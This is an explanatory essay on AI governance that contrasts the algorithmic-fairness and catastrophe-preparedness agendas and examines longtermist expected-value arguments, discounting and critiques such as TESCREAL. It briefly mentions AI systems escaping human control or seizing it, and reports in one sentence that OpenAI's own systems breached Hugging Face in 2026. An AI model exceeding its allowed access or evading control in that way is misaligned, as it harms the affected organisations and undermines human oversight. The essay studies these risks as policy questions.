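# Present harms and future catastrophe in AI governance: algorithmic fairness, preparedness and the politics of time

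## The two agendas, their time horizons and their supporters

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and public institutions meant to control how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the work belongs to one of two agendas. The fairness agenda addresses harms that AI systems cause now, chiefly discrimination, opacity and lack of redress in decisions about people. The preparedness agenda aims to prevent, detect or limit catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Their supporters overlap slightly, and the two groups have often quarrelled in public since 2023.

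A hiring tool illustrates the fairness agenda. An employer uses software to score several hundred CVs by how closely each applicant resembles the firm's past successful employees, and a recruiter reads only the top fifty. If the firm mostly hired men, the scores can favour men even though no programmer intended it, because the wording of a CV and gaps in employment correlate with an applicant's sex. This is algorithmic discrimination, an unjustified difference in how an automated system treats or affects people of different protected groups. Regulators direct their rules at the employer and the software vendor to protect the applicant, who may never learn that a program ranked her. The harm occurs on the day of the decision, and an investigator can in principle identify the person who suffered it. Success is also fairly easy to describe. If the tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every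 100 women, women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men, and an auditor can ask the employer to justify the gap or close it. A rejected applicant should also get an explanation and a way to appeal.

A typical example of the preparedness agenda is the testing of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Legislators often define these models by the computing power used to train them. Before release, evaluators give the model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as breaking into a computer network or solving problems in growing a pathogen. They compare the results with a threshold that the developer set beforehand. If the model crosses it, the developer should strengthen the safeguards, restrict the release or keep the model inside the company. Regulators focus on the developer, before any customer has put the model to a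 particular use. The aim is to protect the general public, including people who will never use the product, from catastrophic risk. This is the chance of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI, with existential risk as the extreme case. Nobody can say when such harm would occur. Success means that it never does, but supporters would struggle to prove that the safeguards worked, because a decade without catastrophe is also what one would see if there had been no danger.

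The two cases differ in their time horizon, the period in which policymakers expect the harm to occur. Academic writers often call this "temporality".

### Acting on something that has not happened

The geographer Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, looked at policies on terrorism, epidemics and climate change and asked how an event that may never occur can justify spending and prohibition today. He argued that officials first have to make the future present in some form, by calculating it (trend lines, models), imagining it (scenarios) or performing it (exercises, war games). AI governance does the same through forecasts of capability, written scenarios of how people might lose control of AI, and staged attacks in which evaluators see how far a model gets. Scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of a desirable or feared technological future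 that many people come to share and that institutions and budgets follow.

Anderson then separated three "logics" of action. The last column of the table applies them to AI, which he did not discuss.

| Logic | When people act | What they do | Anderson's examples | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | After someone has identified a threat, before the damage becomes irreversible | Halt or constrain a process from outside | Moratoriums on new technologies, climate change mitigation | A pause in training more powerful models |
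| Preemption | Before the threat has taken a definite form | Enter the conditions from which it would grow and reshape them | Preemptive war, geo-engineering | Founding a laboratory to reach advanced AI ahead of a less trusted one |
| Preparedness | Once the effects of an event begin to spread | Use capacities built in advance to limit the disruption | Emergency planning, protection of critical infrastructure | Incident response plans, hardened networks |

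Precaution and preemption are both prevention in the everyday sense, because both are meant to stop the event. Preparedness in Anderson's sense means assuming the event will happen and trying to limit the damage. The preparedness agenda in AI is broader and draws on all of these logics. The same capability test can serve as precaution if a bad result delays a release and as preparedness if network defenders use the result to decide what to repair.

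Preemption, which also appears in the table, has shaped the AI industry. OpenAI's backers founded the company partly because they feared that Google would end up controlling advanced AI, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a news guide to the factions. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI, which he thought was too careless about the dangers, and co-founded Anthropic. Anderson observed that preemptive action tends to generate new effects, including new threats. This arguably applies to founding AI companies for safety reasons, which has twice added a strong competitor to the race.

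The sociologist Andrew Lakoff has traced the history of preparedness in the narrow sense. In Lakoff (2007), *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, preparedness becomes prominent when insurers' methods no longer work because nobody can calculate a threat's probability. Lakoff (2008), *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, described how American health and security officials came, over three decades, to treat infectious disease as a problem of preparedness as well as prevention. In *Succeeding through Failure*, the anthropologist Nucho asked him how anyone can judge success when the test is always in the future. Lakoff answered that planners run exercises and simulations, and that when these or a real disaster expose a weakness, the response is usually to invest in more exercises and better early warning. In this sense, he remarked, preparedness "succeeds even when it fails". Planners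 find it harder to ask about causes outside their scheme. For the COVID-19 pandemic, he named social inequality, political polarisation and distrust of experts.

Lakoff also observed that, in the United States, keeping vital systems running in an emergency has broader political support than providing for the population's welfare. His evidence comes from war planning and pandemics, so applying it to AI is an analogy. But it suggests why politicians who don't want to correct unequal treatment might still support protection against a common disaster. Lakoff did not reject preparedness. He said it remained to be seen whether its techniques were sufficient, but that they are "what we have at hand".

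### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Many writers call the concerns of the fairness agenda "near-term" and those of the preparedness agenda "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the pair runs several distinctions together. Some authors defined near-term issues by date (what society is grappling with today) and long-term issues by technology (what arises only once AI is far more advanced), so that the two halves of the contrast did not measure the same thing. Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four dimensions in its place, each a matter of degree:

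- Capabilities: does the work concern current systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher study harms of every size or give priority to the very large?

"Near" and "long" could refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why researchers choose a problem. One may work on present discrimination because the evidence is solid, and another on loss of control because so much would be at stake.

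The hiring tool is at one end of the first three dimensions because it is a current system, its effect is immediate, and investigators understand the harm reasonably well. Other cases combine features from both ends. If an automated decision shuts people out of work or credit and the disadvantage passes to their children, a current system has had a long-term impact. If a criminal uses a model already on the market to help cause an epidemic, the harm is extreme and immediate. Prunkl and Whittlestone studied the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term AI, an area that the binary obscures, and thought that others had neglected it for that reason.

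The labels also lead to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such systems arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem is today, which the survey could not settle.

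Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also objected to nearly every label in the dispute. They argued that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be with us for the foreseeable future, and that it can make people who care about them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" makes its users sound farsighted, although systems that escape control could do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" is a poor name for only one side, because concern for distant generations is also an ethical view. "Safety" is no better if it excludes a person whom the police arrest because of a biased system. In 2026 OpenAI's own systems breached the AI company Hugging Face, which strengthens the objection to "long-term" by showing that at least one worry about control is already a present concern.

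"Present" and "future" are rough labels for clusters of concerns. They are usable as long as nobody infers from them how likely, severe or lasting a harm is.

### How the quarrel became public

The hostility between the two camps predated the letters that made it famous. In August 2022 Vox reported that people in AI ethics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want) sometimes "stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers thought the alignment camp neglected real problems in favor of imagined ones, while many alignment researchers regarded ethics work at the big laboratories as public relations. Some of the sharpest criticism came from an insider, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that some people in long-term policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the harms of deployed systems. The Vox writer pointed out that climate researchers who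 study today's heat waves do not generally denounce those who model the worst case, and suspected that competition for scarce attention and money had made AI researchers less tolerant.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not (Semafor, *The AI factions of Silicon Valley*, 2023).

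Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its case. They objected that the letter passed over how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent, filling the public sphere with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, and asked for rules requiring developers to disclose how they build their systems.

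On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories asked governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for any specific measure, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign than a moratorium. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, answered that scientists should work on known risks, and Gebru objected to hearing the warning from people who had poured billions into the companies concerned. These critics were making an early form of the distraction claim, that attention to future AI catastrophe takes attention, money or regulation away from current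 harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, rejected the premise and said that societies can manage several risks at once.

Commentators were already describing more than two camps. Fortune (2023) counted at least three extremes that June: those who wanted to prevent doomsday; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who was firmly critical of the industry.

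Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from both sides. The ethics side complained that the alignment camp is socially narrow, assigns probabilities without evidence and is useful to companies, which can look responsible by calling for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on their present products. Alignment researchers complained that critics offered insults instead of arguments, and disputed that their field had the larger share of resources. Beneath these complaints, the two sides disagreed about how likely AI agents are to slip out of control, and about whether to help as many people as possible, including future generations, or to help first those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The subject was so sensitive that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references and thanked their commentators without naming them, so an outsider cannot check every grievance.

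### Who supports what in 2026

Digital rights and civil rights organisations, together with academic researchers on bias and accountability, form the core of the fairness agenda. Supporting this agenda is compatible with concern about future risks. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously, according to its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper rejects making artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) the sole focus of policy.

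Loi and colleagues made three criticisms. The first is that much talk of AGI treats its arrival as given, so citizens can debate only how to live with it, not whether they want it. The second is that estimates of extinction risk look like measured frequencies but rest on experts' personal judgements about something without precedent. The third is that weighing enormous numbers of future people against present ones looks neutral but pushes aside rights and dignity, which cannot be converted into quantities. Loi and colleagues also outlined a route to catastrophe that they think forecasters neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and societies that cannot cooperate cannot handle an existential threat. They conceded that establishing how far such a bias extends would take empirical research.

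From this they concluded that the two perspectives stay "structurally at odds" as long as the calculation about future lives dominates. That holds for anyone who accepts the calculation, but not for someone who fears a disaster within ten or twenty years, because most of the people at risk are already alive. AlgorithmWatch's own programme also addresses possible future harms. Besides journalistic investigations of discrimination, data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI, it includes tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights.

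Safety researchers are the oldest supporters of the preparedness agenda. Hinton and Bengio gave it scientific credibility, and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, organised the pause letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Campaigners have joined them, including ControlAI, a British non-profit that pays or sponsors popular video makers to carry its warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Because ControlAI paid for that reach, the larger figure is weak evidence of public support.

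The laboratories are harder to classify. In September 2026, *The New York Times* grouped their leaders by position in a guide that Business Standard ran as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. The guide lists Amodei, who had just published a 3,800-word plan for a global slowdown, among those who want to slow down. It lists Sam Altman of OpenAI under "shifted". Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and came to support a slower pace after the Hugging Face breach. The guide puts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who backs "smart regulation", in the middle. All three are still building frontier models, and critics call Amodei in particular a hypocrite for it.

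The accelerationists oppose them, holding that faster technical progress is inevitable and good for society. The Standard lists Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and puts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in the same camp. Accelerationists accuse the "doomers" of serving companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. Andreessen and his allies finance political action committees that support candidates of both parties, and Anthropic is now leading an effort to match their spending. President Trump has rejected the executives' calls to slow down. Part of the populist right disagrees with him and wants to rein AI in, as do left-wing populists with whom it otherwise has little in common.

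Both September guides sort people chiefly by speed, as slower, faster or somewhere between. Someone concerned about a discriminatory hiring tool has no obvious place on that scale, because the tool needs correcting however fast AI develops. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) do not fit it well either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, and recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse if the technology turns out to be normal. The harms they expect in that case, including inequality, are familiar ones on the fairness agenda.

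### National performance and global justice

Both agendas also compete with a third framing, national performance. Governments that adopt it judge AI policy by its effect on their country's growth, security and rank against rivals. They treat a rule against discrimination or a test before release as a burden, unless it also helps the country stay ahead.

People who adopt the global justice framing judge AI policy by how it distributes benefits, harms and decision-making power between and within countries. They ask who labels the data, who lives beside the data centres, who gets access to the best systems and who took part when governments agreed the rules.

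American policy is the clearest example of the performance framing. After Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026 he had accepted some rules on matters such as child safety and electricity prices, but *AI and Its Discontents*, an openly hostile essay in Dispatches, judged that the goal was still American "dominance". The Internet Governance Project (2026) found this race for dominance incompatible with the story of catastrophe, because belief in catastrophe calls for restraint and collective action between countries, while belief in the race calls for unilateral speed. Yet many of the leading figures want to hold both beliefs.

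The justice framing has fewer powerful sponsors. Bristow and colleagues wrote that fair global access to frontier technology does not fit neatly on either camp's agenda, and they listed its absence from public debate among the harms caused by the dispute between the camps.

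## Philosophical arguments about present and future people

A government that can pay for only one more programme has to compare people whom an algorithm harms this year with people whom a catastrophe might kill decades from now, or prevent from being born. Longtermist philosophers have worked hardest on this comparison. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes their view, roughly, as the claim that having a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone can accept that and still spend most of her money on present needs. Strong longtermism, the version critics usually have in mind, leaves much less room for this.

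### The longtermist case

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, in a passage that Thorstad quotes and disputes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) human lives, leaving out space settlement and digital minds. (An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.) Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives.

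Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, built a more careful version. In outline, it has four steps:

1. A life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
2. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
3. People can do things now that change the probability of extinction, or of civilisation getting stuck in a bad state, and those effects last.
4. So the expected benefit of doing them is far greater than the most that the same money could do over the next hundred years.

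For the second step, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives, starting with Earth alone. Their restricted estimate is 100 trillion (10¹⁴), based on ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a mammal species typically lasts. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because they give some credence to space settlement and conscious computers. The largest scenario dominates any average of this kind. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. They understand why readers distrust a conclusion that depends on such scenarios, so they also repeat the calculation with lower figures.

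The third step answers the objection that the effects of most actions fade. Extinction is an exception, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. So is rule by an AI system, or by a dictator who controlled one, if the regime could keep power for as long as civilisation lasts. Many people would live in the future with or without such a regime, but it would change how well they live.

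Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for the last step was insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000. The table gives their estimates of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| Programme | Main estimate (10²⁴ future lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid survey, 1996 to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
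| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy work | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The restricted estimate requires the least speculation about space and digital minds, but it relies the most on guesswork about AI. On this estimate, AI is the only programme still open to funding that beats bednets, and it has the weakest numerical support. Greaves and MacAskill say plainly that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the 1% to 10% that experts tended to give. They also assumed, on their own judgement, that $1 billion of careful spending would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred.

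They reply that a sceptic would have to assume very low estimates to avoid the conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, AI work would save 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets would save more. They consider such estimates unreasonable but concede that this is contentious.

Their conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns only the next dollar in a world that spent very little on these risks. They weren't sure it would hold if 10% of world output already went to reducing such risks. Greaves and Tarsney warn in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the final step to longtermism may mislead people even if it is correct. An argument about the most important actions available today doesn't establish that governments should decide every choice by its effects on the far future.

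### Two programmes and a discount rate

Two hypothetical programmes cost the same. Programme A is certain to avert 1,000 serious harms. Programme B reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a million, so it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. For now, the comparison treats one serious harm as equal to one death.

| Assumptions | A | B | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
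| Present people only, no discounting | 1,000 | 8,000 | B |
| 3% annual discount rate, catastrophe 50 years away | 1,000 | 1,825 | B |
| True cut in probability ten times smaller, no discounting | 1,000 | 800 | A |
| Ten times smaller, and the 3% rate | 1,000 | 182 | A |
| 100 trillion future lives included, no discounting | 1,000 | 100 million | B |
| Endless future generations included, 3% rate | 1,000 | about 2,600 | B |

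Discounting at 3% for 50 years means dividing by 1.03⁵⁰, or about 4.4. That shrinks B's lead, but B stays ahead unless the catastrophe is more than about 70 years away. A tenfold error in the probability would reverse the ranking, and an error of that size is small in this field. The estimates of extinction risk from pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill cite range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a 12,000-fold difference.

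If future lives are not discounted, counting future generations keeps B ahead of A even when the probability estimate is ten or a hundred times too high. The estimate would have to be 100,000 times too high for A to equal B. With a 3% annual discount rate, the effect of counting future generations almost disappears. If 100 million new lives begin every year forever after the fiftieth year, together they add only about 760 to B's total, less than half of what the present population contributes. At that discount rate, A would be ahead if the probability estimate were ten times too high.

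The result also depends on how much less a wrongful job refusal counts than a death. If ten refusals count as much as one death, A is worth 100, and B is worth more in every row of the table.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether discounting future people is legitimate. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, objects that longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero, while officials assessing a policy must discount for inflation, opportunity costs and the risk that an effect never materialises. Longtermists can accept all of these reasons for discounting, because inflation and opportunity costs concern money, and the chance that an effect never materialises is already included in its probability. Greaves and MacAskill reject pure time preference, which means giving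 a person's welfare less weight merely because she lives later. They call a zero rate "near-essential" and admit that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument.

Nearly all moral philosophers endorse a zero rate of pure time preference. Fewer economists do, with 38% endorsing it in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite. One possible ethical ground for a positive rate is partiality. Parents may favour their own children, and perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who calls this discounting for kinship, defended the idea against some objections but also pointed out its limitations. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it would justify enough discounting to matter.

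One can also accept the zero rate but dispute the number of future lives. Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, partly by ignoring later dangers. Suppose programme B helps humanity through this century, but every later century carries its own 10% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect about ten more centuries, or 100 billion more lives, and B is worth roughly 100,000 lives instead of 100 million. The more dangerous the world is in general, the less longtermists gain by removing one danger, unless they can also argue that the dangerous period will soon pass.

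### Tiny probabilities and unforeseen effects

Greaves and MacAskill regard a further objection, that their argument is "fanatical", as among the most plausible ways for it to fail. Critics call a theory fanatical if it demands, for example, taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people over saving 1,000 for certain. The gamble saves a thousand times more people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the 1,000 die.

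Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas constructed a chain of gambles that starts with a sure, modest benefit. Each later gamble offers a very slightly lower chance of a much bigger prize. If someone prefers the sure benefit to the last gamble and her preferences are consistent, she must refuse to trade at some step. She then turns down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in probability, which also looks unreasonable.

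Governments can perhaps avoid the puzzle. Programme B's one-in-a-million chance is roughly the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on such a drive. The fanaticism objection has more force against a private donor. If $10 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion.

Another worry is that nobody knows what helps. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the value of science and might have spread Christianity by force instead. They reply that a decision can be rational given the information available at the time, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is fair, but the odds of success need to be well above even. If a programme has a 55% chance of lowering a risk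 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a tenth of the intended one, and a tenfold error puts programme A ahead. AI safety work may already have backfired through the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The claims of people alive now

In the calculations so far, a harm is a loss of welfare, regardless of who causes or suffers it. The justice-based case for the fairness agenda starts from what particular people and institutions owe each other. An applicant rejected by a biased program has a complaint against the employer who used it, and against a government that knew about the practice and let it continue. A judge wouldn't dismiss her lawsuit on the grounds that the court's budget could do more good if it were spent on bednets.

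On this view, postponing her claim is a further wrong, because a correction ten years from now won't make up for the years she spent waiting. The people officials ask to wait often belong to groups that have had to wait before. The waiting also has no natural end, because a more capable and more alarming model is always in development.

Philosophers who reject aggregation hold that small benefits to a great many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious claim. Programme B raises each of 8 billion people's chance of survival by one in a million. Compared one at a time, none of those gains is as weighty as the claim of a person who will certainly lose her livelihood.

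Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a voter in a general election, makes only a tiny difference to any other individual, yet in at least some such cases the duty to act is clear. In a footnote crediting an anonymous referee, they concede that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, so the comparison may not hold in cases that do.

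Their argument that strong longtermism is a duty, and not just a view about what is best, faces a related difficulty. They hold that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They find this clearest for a donor choosing a charity or a graduate choosing a career, and slightly less clear for a society dividing its resources. But while a donor who gives to AI safety rather than bednets wrongs nobody, a government that leaves a discriminatory benefits system running to save money for model testing may well breach a duty to the claimants.

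The justice-based case also has weaknesses. Many victims of discrimination are as anonymous as the victims of a future catastrophe, since a rejected applicant may never learn why she was turned down, and an audit protects later applicants whom nobody can name yet. People alive today who could die in a catastrophe also have a claim to protection. The argument implies, at a minimum, that officials may not trade away redress for wrongs, but it implies much less about how to divide the remaining money.

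### Where longtermism comes from

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism by tracing its history. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that in their view share members, ideas and a hope of utopia through technology. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, the values behind much of the drive towards AGI originate in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru and Torres see the transhumanist aim of enhancing human abilities as a successor to the eugenicists' project of improving the human stock. They add that companies talk about benefiting humanity while building systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

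Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It covers people who want opposite policies, including both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, and enthusiasts who are eager for one.

A more basic objection is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation partly for eugenic research, and auditors now use it to expose discrimination. Likewise, whether the four steps of the longtermist argument are sound doesn't depend on who first wrote them down, so a critic has to say which step fails.

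An argument's origins still matter when it depends on its author's judgement. Anyone can check the product of 10¹⁴ and one in a million without knowing who calculated it. But the assumption that $1 billion averts one AI catastrophe in a hundred has no data behind it, so it is reasonable to ask who finds it plausible and whether they all learned to think about AI in the same circles. The same questions apply to phrases such as "humanity's potential", because people can read their own idea of a good future into them without noticing. Gebru and Torres also recommended that engineers build systems for defined tasks, which they can test, instead of one system meant to do everything, and this recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics.

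### Whether extinction makes everything else moot

Some people who give catastrophe priority argue more simply that if everyone dies, nothing else will have mattered. This is partly true, since a pension reform that pays off in 2080 is worthless if nobody is alive then. But extinction would not undo benefits people had already received, such as a job a woman got in 2027. Suppose the chance of extinction over the next 50 years is 10%, or about 0.2% a year. A reform that prevents 1,000 wrongful rejections a year for the next ten years would then lose only about 1% of its expected value.

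The argument also implies that cancer treatment, schools and criminal courts should wait, and few people who use it about algorithmic discrimination would accept that.

Survival has instrumental value for nearly every other goal, so it would be reckless to spend nothing on it. But how much to spend depends on what each additional pound would achieve, as it does for any other goal. Longtermists themselves also care about the quality of what survives. Greaves and MacAskill make their case for AI work using the prospect of a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which doesn't involve extinction. CEPS adds that future people would want education, meaningful work and healthy ecosystems as well as survival. But its complaint that longtermists overlook pandemics doesn't fit Greaves and MacAskill, who give the subject several paragraphs.

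### Arguments that the choice is false

Several researchers think that work on present harms also lowers the risk of catastrophe, so no one has to choose between the two. They propose different mechanisms, and the differences affect what a government should fund.

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh appealed to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. Laws, professional habits and relations between companies and regulators that form around today's systems will still be in place when more powerful ones arrive. If a law lets inspectors examine a hiring model, the state gains trained inspectors and a legal right of access that it can later use on a frontier model. This is plausible for general capacities such as access, expertise and trust, but less plausible for specific tools. For example, an inspector cannot tell whether a model can break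 into a network from the ratio of women's to men's pass rates. Early choices can also set a bad path, for example if officials get used to treating every AI system as an ordinary consumer product.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed a more direct link. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or humanity less able to respond to one, without itself being such a catastrophe. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI as it existed in 2022 could also be a risk factor, by shifting power and by damaging information security.

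Their examples of how AI affects power could all arise without a superintelligent machine. The belief that there is a race with China on AI can discourage cooperation and safety precautions, and make conflict more likely. A government may also struggle to regulate the companies it depends on. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance gives states more power over their citizens.

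Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered this as a hypothesis, attached no probabilities and deliberately left out the ways AI could reduce other risks. They therefore established that the pathways are possible, but not that they add much risk on balance. Their list also only partly overlaps with the fairness agenda. Both include surveillance, but a hiring tool that disadvantages women doesn't obviously make a great-power war more likely, and an official who funded work on present harms only for its effect on existential risk would probably neglect that kind of discrimination.

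Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, tried to connect discrimination to large-scale danger. They begin with a feedback loop in which a sentencing program is biased against a group. Members of that group serve longer terms and find it harder to re-enter society, so more of them reoffend, and engineers train the next program on those records. Bohdal and colleagues model bias as growing like compound interest, with an amplification rate β for each round. At β = 1, the bias stays the same. At 1.05, an invented value, an initial gap grows by 63% in ten rounds and to more than two and a half times its original size in twenty.

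They then treat the resulting resentment as a social stressor that combines with others, above all climate change. Their main example is Syria, where researchers think drought added to the pressures behind the 2011 uprising and the civil war that followed.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Researchers have found single models that amplify the bias in their training data, but Bohdal and colleagues only assume, in what they call a toy model, that β stays above 1 for decades. Lawsuits, audits and retraining all reduce β. Syria's civil war was terrible but did not threaten humanity's survival, so even a society that unfair systems helped to ruin would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

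The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh addresses that distance by distinguishing between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and declining trust interact over years and wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. The route to disaster that AlgorithmWatch describes, through rights violations and weakened democracies, has the same structure.

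If Kasirzadeh is right, some present harms are early parts of the catastrophe, and a government that watches only for a sudden takeover will miss it. But nobody knows where the threshold for collapse lies or how close any society is to it. Until someone does, an advocate can present almost any social problem as a contribution to collapse, and the theory gives a finance ministry little help in ranking these problems.

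The two invented programmes show how much work on present harms would have to reduce catastrophic risk for the bridging arguments to settle the choice between them. Suppose programme A averts its 1,000 harms and also lowers the risk of catastrophe by some fraction of what B achieves. Counting only present people and without discounting, A matches B if that fraction is seven eighths. At the 3% discount rate, the fraction is about 45%. If 100 trillion future lives are included, A has to be almost exactly as good at preventing catastrophe as B, which was designed for it. A link between the two aims therefore doesn't remove the choice unless the link is strong, and none of these writers has measured its strength. They do give good reason to look for projects that serve both purposes, such as rights of inspection or limits on surveillance, before arguing over the rest.

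### Anticipating harm, and who "we" are

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify the moral problems of a technology early enough to change its design. He thinks it suits AI because progress is fast, new models can reach millions of users through a software update, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and designers can still alter the product.

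He uses algorithmic discrimination as his example of success. He thinks the damage so far is smaller than a reader of the academic literature might have feared, because researchers exposed the biases early, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. If he is right, the fairness agenda was itself once a warning about the future. It also shares a problem with preparedness, because the harms would be smaller than feared whether the warnings had worked or had been exaggerated.

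To avoid prophecy, Lazar limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within that horizon, the analyst asks what would become more likely in our existing society if a plausible extension of today's systems gained a certain ability. Lazar's example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. He expects them to concentrate power further in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, though he does not call that outcome inevitable. A regulator can act on such a finding without estimating the odds of extinction.

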